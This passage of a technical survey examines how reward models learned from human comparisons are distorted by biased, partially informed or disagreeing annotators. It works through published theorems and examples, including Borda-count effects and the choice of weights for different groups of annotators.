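
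The negative theorem applies to any task with continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any finite set of demonstrations and any tolerance, however small, Hong and colleagues construct a person whose action probabilities are within that tolerance of the assumed ones (in Kullback-Leibler divergence) in every state and for every reward. The demonstrated actions are the ones this person is most likely to take. Yet the squared distance between the inferred and true reward parameters is more than half the largest possible.

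In their example, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines whether low or high actions earn more. The person follows the assumed model except when θ is almost 0, when she greatly overrates a tiny range of actions around 1. The learner then sees her choose 1 and wrongly infers that θ is near 1. The range can be so narrow that it hardly affects the divergence.

Such a person would almost never act within that range, so a dataset of such actions is very unlikely. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the construction is adversarial and unlikely to arise in practice. It also has no direct counterpart in comparisons, because a label has only two possible values and so has no narrow range. If the divergence between the assumed and true probabilities for a pair is at most 0.001, they differ by at most about 2 percentage points.

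### When the error stays in proportion

The positive theorem assumes strong log-concavity. This means that the logarithm of an action's probability, viewed as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. It therefore has a single peak and no flat stretches. Under this assumption,

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) D,

where θ̃ is the inferred parameter, θ* is the true one, and D is the divergence between the true and assumed human models at the true reward, averaged over the states the person visits. The bound is linear in the squared distance, so the human model's divergence has to fall by a factor of four to halve the limit on the distance itself.

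The assumption fails if an action becomes less attractive and then more attractive again as a parameter rises. Hong and colleagues give an example of a small grid where going up is optimal when the parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. They also assume that the data uniquely identify the true reward.

Their printed proof has a gap. The last step discards a term as though it were a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is never negative. But the term compares probabilities under the inferred reward while averaging over actions taken under the true one, so it can be negative. With unlimited data, a shorter argument gives the same bound:

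1. The expected loss at any θ equals a constant plus D(θ), the divergence between the true choices and the assumed model at θ.
2. The learner picks the θ̃ with the lowest loss. If the loss curves upwards by at least c, the loss at θ* is higher by at least (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ*‖².
3. Therefore ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c)[D(θ*) − D(θ̃)]. D(θ̃) is a true divergence and cannot be negative, so dropping it gives the bound.

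This version requires curvature only in the assumed model, and only on average over the data. It does not cover sampling error.

Hong and colleagues also bound D for particular biases. If a person's discount factor is γ* and the learner assumes γ̃, D is at most 2|A|R|γ̃ − γ*| / [(1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)], where |A| is the number of actions and R the largest reward. With five actions, a largest reward of 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.9, the limit is 1,200, which is far too large to guarantee anything useful. The formula shows that the error shrinks as the bias does, but it is little help in estimating how large the error is.

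The experiments give a better idea of how large the reward error is. In three small grids, an agent could head for a distant goal of unknown value or stop at a nearer point worth 1. Simulated demonstrators underestimated either the chance of slipping or the importance of later rewards. In a spacecraft landing game, the unknown parameter was the landing pad's position, and the demonstrators either misjudged their engines or had not finished learning to fly. As the divergence increased, the reward error grew less than proportionally.

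Ten people also played the landing game, and the researchers trained a policy to imitate them. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the assumed model of their play moved from near-optimal towards the imitation policy, the inferred position became steadily more accurate. This is encouraging, but models don't usually improve as smoothly as they do when the correct answer is blended in. Every test had only one unknown reward parameter, so none could show whether the learner would confuse two features.

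Hong and colleagues measure distance between parameters because a small difference between rewards could lead to a large loss of return in an unknown test environment. The theorem therefore does not bound how badly a policy trained on the inferred reward might perform.

### What carries over to comparisons

The three-step argument applies to comparisons if labels replace actions. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, and x lists the differences in features between two segments. The logistic loss for a pair has curvature p(1 − p)(u · x)² in any direction u of the weights, where p is the predicted probability. The feature differences therefore have to cover every direction, and p can't be very close to 0 or 1, as in Bakshi and Bose's error bound.

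Without this coverage, a small error in the human model can still make the learned reward very wrong. The annotator in the earlier example should value a box's size and ignore its redness, so the true weights are 1 and 0. In 99% of pairs, one box is both larger and redder by 1, and she judges these pairs correctly. In the other 1%, the larger box is less red, and she prefers it 27% of the time instead of 73%. The average divergence from the assumed model is only 0.0046, but the fitted weights are 0 and 1, so the learned reward values redness and ignores size.

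Now suppose size and redness favour different boxes in half the pairs, and she makes smaller mistakes on those pairs, with the same average divergence. If the mistakes favour redness, the fitted weights are about 0.85 and 0.15. Good coverage limits how much the fit can magnify a bias but does not remove it. For the length bias from the start of this section, better coverage would only make the estimate of 0.5 per 100 words more exact.

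### Does a slight error multiply the labels needed?

*The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis by Guo (2026), contains a much more worrying result about ranking n items whose closest rewards differ by Δ. If annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the ranking requires on the order of n log n/Δ² random comparisons. Guo claims that if their choice probabilities depart from the model by any nonzero amount m, it requires at least on the order of n²/m².

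This cannot be right for small m, because the number of comparisons required would grow without limit as the annotators came closer to following the model. Suppose 10,000 comparisons are enough to rank 100 items correctly 95% of the time when annotators follow the model exactly. If each label's probability is off by at most one in a million, the probability of any outcome for the whole dataset changes by at most 10,000 times that, or 1 percentage point. The same procedure therefore still succeeds at least 94% of the time with 10,000 comparisons, while Guo's formula would require something like 10¹⁶.

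The proof sketch does not support the formula either. It limits the information in each useful comparison to roughly 4Δ²/m² when m is small. Fewer comparisons are needed when each gives more information, so completing the calculation gives a requirement proportional to n²m²/Δ², which decreases as m decreases. Guo also treats disagreement between annotators as evidence of a large m, although the Bradley-Terry model itself predicts disagreement whenever two items are close.

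Systematic error does create a different threshold. In Guo's example Δ is 0.008, so an annotator who follows the model prefers the better of the two closest items 50.2% of the time. A consistent error of half a percentage point towards the worse item makes it the majority choice. More comparisons of the pair then only increase the learner's confidence in the wrong order.

### Treating a biased person as merely noisy

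Learners that allow for human error at all usually assume logistic noise around good decisions. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied systematic errors in *Human irrationality*. They simulated demonstrators with biases such as optimism, short-sightedness and an illusion of control over chance events. Each bias changes one part of how the demonstrator calculates an action's value. The learner then used Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about the reward.

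Chan and colleagues' main test used 20 random tasks, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible rewards. They scored the learner by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the true reward. Before seeing any behaviour, the learner gives each reward a probability of 1/64, for a loss of 4.16. They found that a learner that wrongly assumes logistic noise can do worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations, because it can become confident in a false reward and give the true one a probability below 1/64.

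In one of their grids, a person who plans only a few steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because she does not consider a better one farther away. A learner that assumes she considered both wrongly infers that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the farther one.

When the learner modelled the bias correctly, it often inferred the reward better than it would have from a perfectly rational demonstrator. Every type of bias improved inference at some strength, except a distorted perception of gains and losses. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, far-sighted drivers merged into traffic whatever their reward, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about it, and observing them reduced the log loss only from 1.386 to 1.383. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and observing them reduced the loss to 0.690.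 Departures from perfect choice can therefore carry information, as logistic noise does in comparisons, if the learner models their form correctly.

Knowing roughly what form a person's bias takes may be enough. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed logistic noise. The same was true of a learner that assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness. Getting the full advantage would still require a precise model of the person. All the demonstrators in the study were simulated.

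Skalse and Abate (2024) study which errors in the assumed human model are safe in inverse reinforcement learning with unlimited data. They call an assumed model robust to a different true model if it can reproduce any behaviour the true model generates, and if every reward it infers from that behaviour is equivalent to the true reward for the intended purpose. Suppose the purpose is to find the optimal policies and the learner assumes that people choose actions by logistic choice over Q-values. This assumption is robust as long as people's most frequent action in each state is optimal, with ties only between optimal actions. A wrong temperature is also safe, because it changes only the scale of the inferred reward.

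Any error in the assumed discount factor, however small, can make the learned reward unsafe to optimise. Behaviour of this kind leaves potential shaping undetermined, so a learner that assumes discount γ̃ may add γ̃Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. If an agent then optimises the result with the true discount γ, the added term equals harmless shaping plus (γ̃ − γ)Φ(s′). With an error of 0.01 and a potential of 1,000 in some state, the agent gets an extra reward of 10 each time it arrives there. Hong and colleagues' bound avoids this problem by assuming that the data identify the reward uniquely. Regret comparisons also leave the shaping undetermined, so a learner that uses them has the same problem unless it fixes the shaping safely, for instance by using the optimal advantage as the reward.

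### Options the annotator never considered

A learner can also be wrong about what a person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive, brightly packaged bag of peanuts because it is the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered a cheaper bag infers that she likes bright packaging.

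Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that she prefers bright packaging by 2 or low prices by 2. If she noticed only one bag, her purchase is not evidence for either preference. But a robot that assumes logistic choice still raises the probability that she prefers bright packaging from 50% to 88% after one purchase, and to 99.8% after three.

Freedman and colleagues used simulated demonstrations on four grids, each containing lava and a goal, to test what happens when a robot is wrong about which paths a person could have chosen. They varied whether the best path was available to the person, and whether the robot's assumed set of paths was too small, too large or partly different. The median loss of return was zero in every condition, because the robot's beliefs often did not shift enough to change its policy. The average loss was largest when the robot's assumed set wrongly included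 the best path and also left out some of the paths the person did have. The worst losses in that condition were about ten times those in the conditions closest to it. In the extreme case, the person's choice is the worst option in the robot's assumed set under her true reward, so the robot's beliefs move towards the opposite reward.

They also prove that the effects of these mistakes on return can average to zero. The proof assumes that the person would make the same choice from either set, and that the robot is equally likely to mistake the first set for the second as the second for the first. Swapping the sets then exactly reverses the effect on return. Real errors are unlikely to be so balanced. In another test, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal, so she demonstrated a long path through lava instead of the best path, which avoided the lava and never reached the goal.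 The robot inferred that she had rejected the safer path, so it performed much worse.

A pairwise comparison can include an option that the person choosing never considered, even though the program displayed both. A user may click the first of two answers without reading the second, or an annotator may stop reading a long answer halfway. If the log records either choice as an ordinary preference, the learner makes the same mistake as the robot with the peanuts.

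### Annotators who see part of the behaviour

Annotators may also look carefully at both clips and still miss something that affects the reward. Suppose a robot can put toys in a cupboard, which earns 3 minus 1 for the extra time, or push them under a sofa, which earns 0. The camera shows only the floor. The annotator believes that a clean floor means the toys are in the cupboard nine times out of ten, so she values a clean floor at 2.7. If she doesn't treat the extra time as evidence of where the toys went, she scores the cupboard clip at 1.7 and the sofa clip at 2.7, and prefers the sofa clip 73% of the time. A reward learned as if she saw everything will train the robot to push toys under the sofa.

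Modelling her view correctly prevents this false inference but does not reveal the missing reward. Let t be the value of toys in the cupboard and h the value of toys under the sofa, both compared with toys left on the floor. Her answers determine only that 0.9t + 0.1h = 2.7. The true values, t = 3 and h = 0, fit this equation, but so do t = 2.7 and h = 2.7, or t = 2 and h = 9. Her beliefs can also become out of date during training, because a clean floor is weaker evidence of tidying when the robot hides toys more often.

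In the opposite case, the learner has incomplete information. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, consider a system that observes a user's text but not the user's goals or beliefs. It estimates the hidden state with a learned model of how that state changes, then fits a Bradley-Terry reward to features of the estimates. Their bound on the reward error has three parts. The first comes from sampling and vanishes as comparisons accumulate, while the second comes from errors in the learned model and remains however many comparisons are collected. The third comes from stabilising the fit when the features vary too little in some direction.

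Mistakes about the hidden state can build up over time. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that when α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) is below 1, the accumulated error is at most 1/(1 − α) times the error added at each step, or at most twice that error if α is 0.5. κ_P is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions from any two states under the same action, and κ_Φ is the corresponding overlap between the observations those states produce. In a deterministic task where different states lead to different next states, κ_P is 0 and α is at least 1, so the guarantee does not apply.

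### A biased artificial labeller

Developers often use a language model to label comparisons because it is much cheaper than asking people. These labellers have consistent biases, for instance towards long or flattering answers. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines many artificial labels with a few trusted ones, and tests the method on a known reward.

At each training step, the learner computes the direction in which to adjust the reward, called the gradient, in three ways: from trusted labels on n pairs, from artificial labels on the same n pairs, and from artificial labels on a much larger set. It combines them as

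g = a · g(trusted) + b · g(artificial, large set) + (1 − a − b) · g(artificial, same pairs).

If B is the average difference between the artificial and trusted gradients, the combination has a bias of (1 − a)B. Earlier methods set a = 1 to remove the bias completely, but the small number of trusted labels then makes the gradient noisy. Frankel and colleagues accept some bias in return for less noise. With a very large set of artificial labels, the best choice is

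a = B² / (B² + S/n),

where S is the part of the trusted gradient's variance that the artificial labels cannot predict. If S is 1 and there are 50 trusted labels, a is 0.33 when the size of B is 0.1, and 0.93 when it is 0.5. The method estimates the right balance during training.

In the synthetic test, the ground-truth reward was a weighted sum of 20 features. The artificial labeller used the same weights plus an error in one fixed direction, and always picked the answer it scored higher. The learner had 50 trusted labels and 5,000 artificial ones. When the labeller's error was small, the method ranked new pairs almost as accurately as training on artificial labels alone, and more accurately than the methods that require zero bias. Accuracy declined gradually as the error grew. The gains came mostly from pairs with small reward gaps.

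The researchers had the true weights, but they reported accuracy on new pairs. They did not report the distance between the learned and true rewards or the return of a policy. A policy trained on the learned reward might therefore still exploit the remaining bias.

They also trained a reward model on a public dataset of preferences, treating 5% of its human labels as trusted and using weaker reward models as artificial labellers. The table shows accuracy on held-out human preferences.

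| Labeller's agreement with people | Trusted labels only | All labels pooled | Zero-bias correction | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

Pooling the labels did harm once the labeller's agreement with people fell to 66%, and the corrected methods did better throughout. The last row is puzzling because its labeller was an untrained network that agreed with people only as often as chance, yet adding its labels raised accuracy by 5 percentage points. The paper does not explain this gain. It may come from a side effect such as discouraging large weights. If so, the same effect could account for some of the improvement in the other rows.

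### The outside information that remedies need

More labels from the same annotators cannot separate their bias from the reward, so every remedy needs some other source of information. The most direct remedy is to include pairs whose true reward gap the experimenter already knows. To measure the length bias, she could pad an answer with 100 words that leave its quality unchanged. If annotators prefer the padded version 62% of the time, the bias is 0.5. About 1,700 such labels would measure it to within 0.1. This works only if the padding is neutral and annotators treat it like the extra words in naturally long answers.

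A developer who knows the type of bias but only guesses its strength can still benefit from correcting for it. In the earlier example, where the bias adds 0.5 per 100 words, subtracting 0.4 moves the best length from 550 words to 350, close to the true optimum of 300. Mistaking the type can be worse than doing nothing. If the developer wrongly believes that annotators dislike length and adds 0.5 per 100 words to compensate, the best length becomes 800 words. The type is also difficult to learn from behaviour alone. Hong and colleagues cite a 2019 paper in which Shah and colleagues tried to learn biases from demonstrations of several similar tasks and concluded that this was hard without prior knowledge.

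A correction that uses trusted labels, like ABC-Align, is more general because the developer doesn't need to know what form the bias takes, but the labels must come from somebody who doesn't share that bias. If people also favour long answers, correcting an artificial labeller to match their judgements leaves their own preference for length in place. Some tasks offer a better standard because a program can check the result, though no such check exists for whether an essay is persuasive or a reply is kind. Frankel and colleagues trained a language model on school mathematics problems, using a correctness check for 5% of the prompts and a noisy reward model for the rest. The model solved 72.1% of new problems, about 1.5 to 2 percentage points more than with the zero-bias correction.

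To correct errors about which answers an annotator compared or what she could see, a developer needs information about the labelling process. The developer can record which answers she opened and how far she read, and discard comparisons in which she did not see both answers. If the display leaves out some of the behaviour being judged, the annotator needs access to what is missing, such as footage from a second camera or the full record of a program's actions. She still has to notice and understand this extra information.

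## What is learned when annotators want different things?

Random flips and shared biases are errors in judging by a common reward, but annotators can also disagree without error because they want different things. Suppose 60% of annotators value answer A above answer B by 3, and 40% value B above A by 10. If all of them follow logistic choice exactly, the larger group chooses A 95% of the time and the smaller group almost never does. When a developer pools their labels, A wins 57% of the comparisons, and the learner fits a reward gap of 0.29 in favour of A. But the average reward across annotators favours B by 2.2 (0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 10 = −2.2).

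The pooled labels barely reflect how strongly the smaller group prefers B. An annotator who prefers B by 4 already chooses it 98% of the time, so a stronger preference hardly changes her answers. If the smaller group preferred B by only 4, A would win 57.9% of comparisons instead of 57.2%, but the average reward would then favour A by 0.2.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes an assistant for college applicants, most of whom have high incomes. The high-income applicants prefer answers that leave out a grant for low-income students, so the learned reward favours leaving it out, although the few who need the grant lose far more than the others gain. "Hidden context" is the paper's term for anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity.

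### Why no single reward fits

A single reward can always match the pooled choice rate between two answers, but it usually can't match all the pairwise rates among three. Suppose half the annotators value A above B by 4 and B above C by 4, and the other half are indifferent among all three. In the pooled labels, A beats B 74% of the time and B beats C 74% of the time. A single Bradley-Terry model that fits these two rates predicts that A beats C 89% of the time, but the pooled rate is 75%. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that one Bradley-Terry model cannot represent a mixture of different ones.

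*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* gives an exact test. A single reward fits the data if and only if we can assign each option a positive number so that the odds of choosing one option over another equal the ratio of their numbers. Here the odds are 2.9 for A over B and for B over C, so a single reward would require odds of 8.2 for A over C. The actual odds are 3, so no single reward fits. Data can pass the test even when annotators disagree, since any data on two options pass. Data also pass if a developer draws each winner from a "good" text generator and each loser, independently, from a "bad" one. The learned reward then measures how much more often the good generator produces an answer than the bad one does.

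### Comparing one person's reward with another's

The claim that average reward favours B assumes that a unit of reward means the same for everyone. We cannot verify this from choices, because they do not separate the scale of a reward from the temperature. If the smaller group instead had a true gap of 1 and a temperature of 0.1, its labels would be the same, but the average reward would favour A by 1.4.

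Theorists usually assume a way to compare rewards between people. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) restricts everyone's rewards to the range from 0 to 1 and gives everyone the same temperature. An annotator who answers more consistently then counts as having more at stake, though she may simply be more attentive. One could instead rescale each person's rewards so that her best option scores 1 and her worst scores 0, but this gives someone with a mild preference the same influence as someone with a great deal to lose.

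*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) justifies averaging with Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. The theorem shows that if individuals and society both maximise expected utility, and society respects unanimous preferences, then society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. It does not determine the weights, so it does not remove the objection to averaging.

### Pooled labels and the Borda count

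Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward function fitted to pooled labels ranks options in the same order as their Borda counts. An option's Borda count, named after a voting rule, is its average probability of winning against the available options. The result holds when the data are unlimited, every pair appears equally often, the reward function can give each option any value, and the loss includes a small penalty on large rewards so that a finite best fit exists.

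The reason is visible without the penalty. Let p(a, b) be the pooled probability that annotators choose a over b, û the fitted reward and σ the logistic curve. At the best fit, the slope of the loss is zero for every option a, which gives

Σ_b σ(û(a) − û(b)) = Σ_b p(a, b),

where both sums include a itself as a tie. The fit therefore matches each option's total of predicted wins to its total of recorded wins. The left side is the same increasing function of û(a) for every option, so the option with more recorded wins gets the higher reward. The penalty does not change this order.

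Shirali and colleagues give an example with three answers, here called X, Y and Z, and two annotator groups of equal size. The win rates in the last column follow from logistic choice at temperature 1.

| Answer | Reward, group 1 | Reward, group 2 | Average reward | Average win rate against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 53.6% |
| Y | 1 | 9 | 5.0 | 51.1% |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 45.2% |

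Y has the highest average reward. It also beats X in 50.2% of the pooled comparisons and Z in 52.0%. The fitted reward still ranks X first, because X beats Z in 57.5% of comparisons, more often than Y does. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known weakness of the Borda rule, which can fail to pick an option that beats every other head to head.

If annotators always choose the option they value more, an option's Borda count is its average percentile across their individual rankings. The count doesn't reflect how strongly annotators prefer an option, so a top-ranked answer that saves someone from disaster counts the same as one that is only slightly better than the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this can be an advantage, since following the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The Borda rule also gives annotators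 a reason to misreport their preferences, because someone who wants X to win can help by ranking its closest rival last.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled order matches the average reward when people's deviations from that average are independent across options and have the same distribution for each option. The result excludes some unusual distributions. These conditions are plausible for momentary lapses of judgement but much less so for tastes, because someone who likes one long answer probably likes others.

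### The choice of pairs and the care of annotators

Because no single reward fits the pooled labels, the fitted reward depends on which pairs the developer shows annotators. In Shirali and colleagues' example, suppose the developer samples X and Y equally often. If Z makes up 2% of the sampled answers, the fitted reward ranks Y above X, but at 4% it ranks X above Y.

One study used 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and estimated a reward for each answer option in each political group. Changing how often the options were compared would change their Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136. In half the cases, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability between options was enough. The rewards came from a choice model applied to survey answers, not from comparisons, so the results show how sensitive the Borda ranking is for realistic differences in opinion,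 not how often it has misled a developer.

When annotators want different things, temperature can change the order of the fitted rewards as well as their scale. In the example, doubling everyone's temperature moves Y above X when all pairs are equally common. Differences in temperature between annotators can also determine which option ranks higher. Suppose half the annotators value A above B by 1 and the other half value B above A by 1, so the two options have the same average reward. If those who prefer A have a temperature of 0.2 and those who prefer B have a temperature of 2, A wins 69% of the pooled comparisons. The fitted reward is then 0.78 higher for A, the option preferred by the more careful group.

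Aouad and colleagues derive a formula for how much each annotator influences the fit. They assume that rewards are weighted sums of features, and that feature differences between compared answers follow a normal distribution. The fitted weights then point in the direction of

E[w(β) β],

where β is an annotator's own set of feature weights and w(β) is the average of p(1 − p) over her choices, with p her probability of choosing the first answer. Annotators who choose decisively have a small w. With one feature whose differences have a standard deviation of 1, an annotator who gives it a weight of 10 pulls the fit only 1.9 times as hard as one who gives it a weight of 1. A plain average would count her preference ten times as heavily.

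They also state that the influence of the most decisive annotators falls to zero, but this seems to be a mistake. For such annotators, w shrinks in inverse proportion to the size of β, so their product levels off at a positive value. The 40% in the opening example still affect the result, which is why A wins only 57% of the comparisons and not 95%.

### When can the average reward be recovered?

If each annotator contributes one anonymous comparison, no method can always recover the order of average rewards, however many annotators there are. Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by distortion, which is the highest achievable average reward divided by the average reward of what the method selects, in the worst case. They prove that with many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

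(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

where β is now 1 divided by the shared temperature. For β = 5 this is 2.53.

The proof uses a population in which each answer wins half its pooled comparisons against any other. With β = 5, this happens when 19.9% of people give one special answer a reward of 1 and all others 0, while everyone else gives the special answer 0 and the others 0.1. The special answer has an average reward of 0.199 and the others 0.080, but the special answer cannot be identified from the labels.

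Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no permitted alternative beats in more than half of pooled comparisons, has the best possible worst-case guarantee. Fitting one reward has a weaker guarantee. Its distortion is at most 6.4 for β = 5 if the policy is unrestricted, but can grow exponentially with β if the policy must stay close to a reference model. For some ways of choosing which answers to pair, its distortion has no upper limit. These are worst cases, and because distortion is a ratio, it also depends on where the reward scale has its zero. If everyone's reward for every answer in the example were 1 higher, no choice would change, but the ratio of average rewards would fall from 2.5 to 1.1.

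Pooled comparisons can recover the order of options by average reward if people's reward gaps between two options are spread symmetrically around the average gap, as Aouad and colleagues assume. If the average gap is zero, every deviation towards one option is matched by an equal deviation towards the other, so each wins half the time. Raising the average gap in one option's favour raises its win rate, so the option that wins more than half the time has the higher average reward. The paper's formal assumption reads as symmetry in each option's rewards taken separately, which is not enough to guarantee symmetry in the gaps.

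Two equally large groups are always symmetric in this sense, and the majority orders X, Y and Z correctly on every pair. The standard fit goes wrong because it matches win totals. Aouad and colleagues' sign estimator instead picks the reward whose order agrees with the most labels. Its drawback is that it needs a lot of data. Establishing a 50.2% majority between X and Y with 95% confidence would take about 150,000 labels on that pair. In a simulation that used language-model personas calibrated to real users and did not impose symmetry, the estimator disagreed with the population's average preferences on 8% of pairs, compared with 12% for the standard fit. The estimator would not help in the opening example, where the gaps of 3 and −10 are far from symmetric.

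Asking each annotator the same question several times works without symmetry. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, assume a known temperature shared by everyone, and independent answers each time. If an annotator chooses A in W of d comparisons, one of their methods estimates her gap, at temperature 1, as

H(W) − H(d − W), where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H(0) = 0.

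If an annotator chooses A four times out of five, the estimate of their preference for A is 2.08 − 1 = 1.08. The method then averages these estimates over annotators. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A by 1.5 and 40% prefer B by 3. The average preference then favours B by 0.3, although A wins 51% of single comparisons. The expected estimate still favours A with up to four answers per annotator, but it favours B by 0.01 with five answers and by 0.11 with ten.

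Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average reward between two options, and that no method can do better. Fitting each annotator's gap within its permitted range and then averaging can require on the order of 1/Δ² repeats, because cutting off estimates at the edge of the range biases them. Another of their methods draws the number of repeats at random and used an average of between 1 and 2.24 repeats in one set of simulations.

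The logarithmic rate leaves out a constant that rises steeply with the strength of preferences. In the opening example, the harmonic formula needs about 50 answers from every annotator before its expected estimate favours B. People also remember their answers, and an annotator who repeats one for consistency adds no information. Gölz and colleagues allow for this in their model. Many platforms collect too few answers from each person. Aiyer and Shao cite a dataset from a chatbot-rating website with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

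Two answers from the same person are enough to separate disagreement from noise. If all annotators had the same small preference for A and chose it 57% of the time, they would choose it twice in a row 33% of the time. In the opening example, the figure is 54%. Shirali and colleagues use such pairs of labels to estimate how much reward gaps vary, then correct the predicted choice probability for that variation. The correction is approximate and works best when the variation is moderate.

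Shirali and colleagues also found an exact method that works when every type of annotator labels every pair. It keeps only the unanimous labels, because the log-odds that all types choose X, given that they all agree, equal the sum of their reward gaps. For X and Y the gaps are 5 and −6, and unanimous choices of Y are e times as common as unanimous choices of X, so the log-odds are −1, which is the correct sum. But the two groups agree on this pair only 0.9% of the time. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any exact loss of this kind that trains a policy directly has to discard the disagreements. Learning a separate reward for each type and averaging them avoids discarding them, but requires training several models.

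### Rewards with a spread

A single reward can express disagreement only by shrinking the gap between two answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose models that estimate a range of rewards for each answer. One version gives each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and predicts

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Another assigns probabilities to a fixed set of reward levels. Both treat the rewards of the two answers as independent draws, although the same annotator judges both.

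The researchers tested the models on HH-RLHF, in which some annotators judged how helpful responses were and others how harmless, without telling the models which. When they trained the mean-and-spread version on each set of labels separately, the share of variation in reward explained by the text was 0.89 for helpfulness and 0.77 for harmlessness. It fell to 0.53 on the combined data, a sign that the labels mixed different criteria. They then tried prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. The version with fixed levels did so for 32% when it scored each answer by its mean, but for only 13% when it used the lowest 1% of each answer's range, so the improvement came from using the spread cautiously. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, against 68%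 for the standard model.

Binary labels may not determine how much annotators' rewards for an answer vary. If A beats B 84% of the time, their mean rewards could differ by 1 with a combined standard deviation of 1, or by 4 with a combined standard deviation of 4. Comparing more answers to the same prompt helps, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of unknown means and standard deviations. After fixing a zero and a unit, there are four unknowns but only three pairwise choice rates for three answers, while five answers give eight unknowns and ten rates. When a dataset has only two answers per prompt, the model has to rely on similarities between prompts.

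*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves that comparisons cannot determine a constant added to all the means or a common scale for the means and standard deviations, however many answers there are. Within one prompt, neither change affects how the answers rank by mean or by any percentile. But comparisons made only within prompts also allow the scale to differ from prompt to prompt, so they cannot show which prompts people disagree about most.

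Reference labels, which record whether an answer exceeds each of two fixed levels of quality, supply the missing zero and unit. In the paper's experiments on real data, these labels came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges. The researchers set the two levels at symmetric low and high percentiles of the judges' scores. They report better reward models and policies on four datasets with frequent disagreement. However, these labels tie the scale to the outside judge, so the learned spread does not directly measure how much the annotators differ. Labels from the annotators themselves would allow a direct measure if everyone meant the same thing by each level, which again assumes that rewards are comparable across people.

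### Several rewards and one decision

A developer could instead try to recover each group's reward, but anonymous comparisons are a poor basis for this. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) reports that Zhao and Xia proved by explicit counterexample in 2019 that a mixture of Bradley-Terry models is not identifiable in general. Generic identifiability is a weaker property that allows such failures only for exceptional parameter values. Recording who gave each label makes the task easier, because the learner can then fit a reward for each annotator or group that has answered enough questions.

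The developer also has to decide whether annotators who disagree actually want different things. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, assume one ideal judge and treat every source of labels as an imperfect copy. Over K rounds of learning with M sources, their method loses a total return on the order of √(K/M) + ω, where ω limits how far each source's choice probabilities depart from the ideal judge's in total. With 10,000 rounds, going from one source to four halves √(K/M) from 100 to 50, but adding sources does not reduce ω. If the majority's reward were the ideal in the opening example, this view would treat the 40% who prefer B as mistaken, even though their labels would be the same if they simply wanted something else.

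Knowing every group's reward exactly does not determine which option to choose. For X, Y and Z, the average reward selects Y, the Borda count selects X, and a rule that maximises the reward of the worse-off group selects Z. Shirali and colleagues argue for a weighted average because rules such as the last depend on zero points that cannot be inferred from comparisons. For example, adding 5 to all of group 1's rewards changes none of its choices, but the worse-off rule then selects Y. They assume that the scale of each group's reward is known, and their argument does not determine the weights.

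*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* argues that every way of learning from pooled preferences contains a rule for collective decisions, whether or not the developer chose it. Shirali and colleagues prefer equal weights but call the choice a social and policy question, since a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight. In the opening example, B wins if each person gets equal weight, and A wins only if the larger group gets more than 77% of the weight. More comparisons could make the estimates of 3 and 10 more precise, but they could not show which weights are right.
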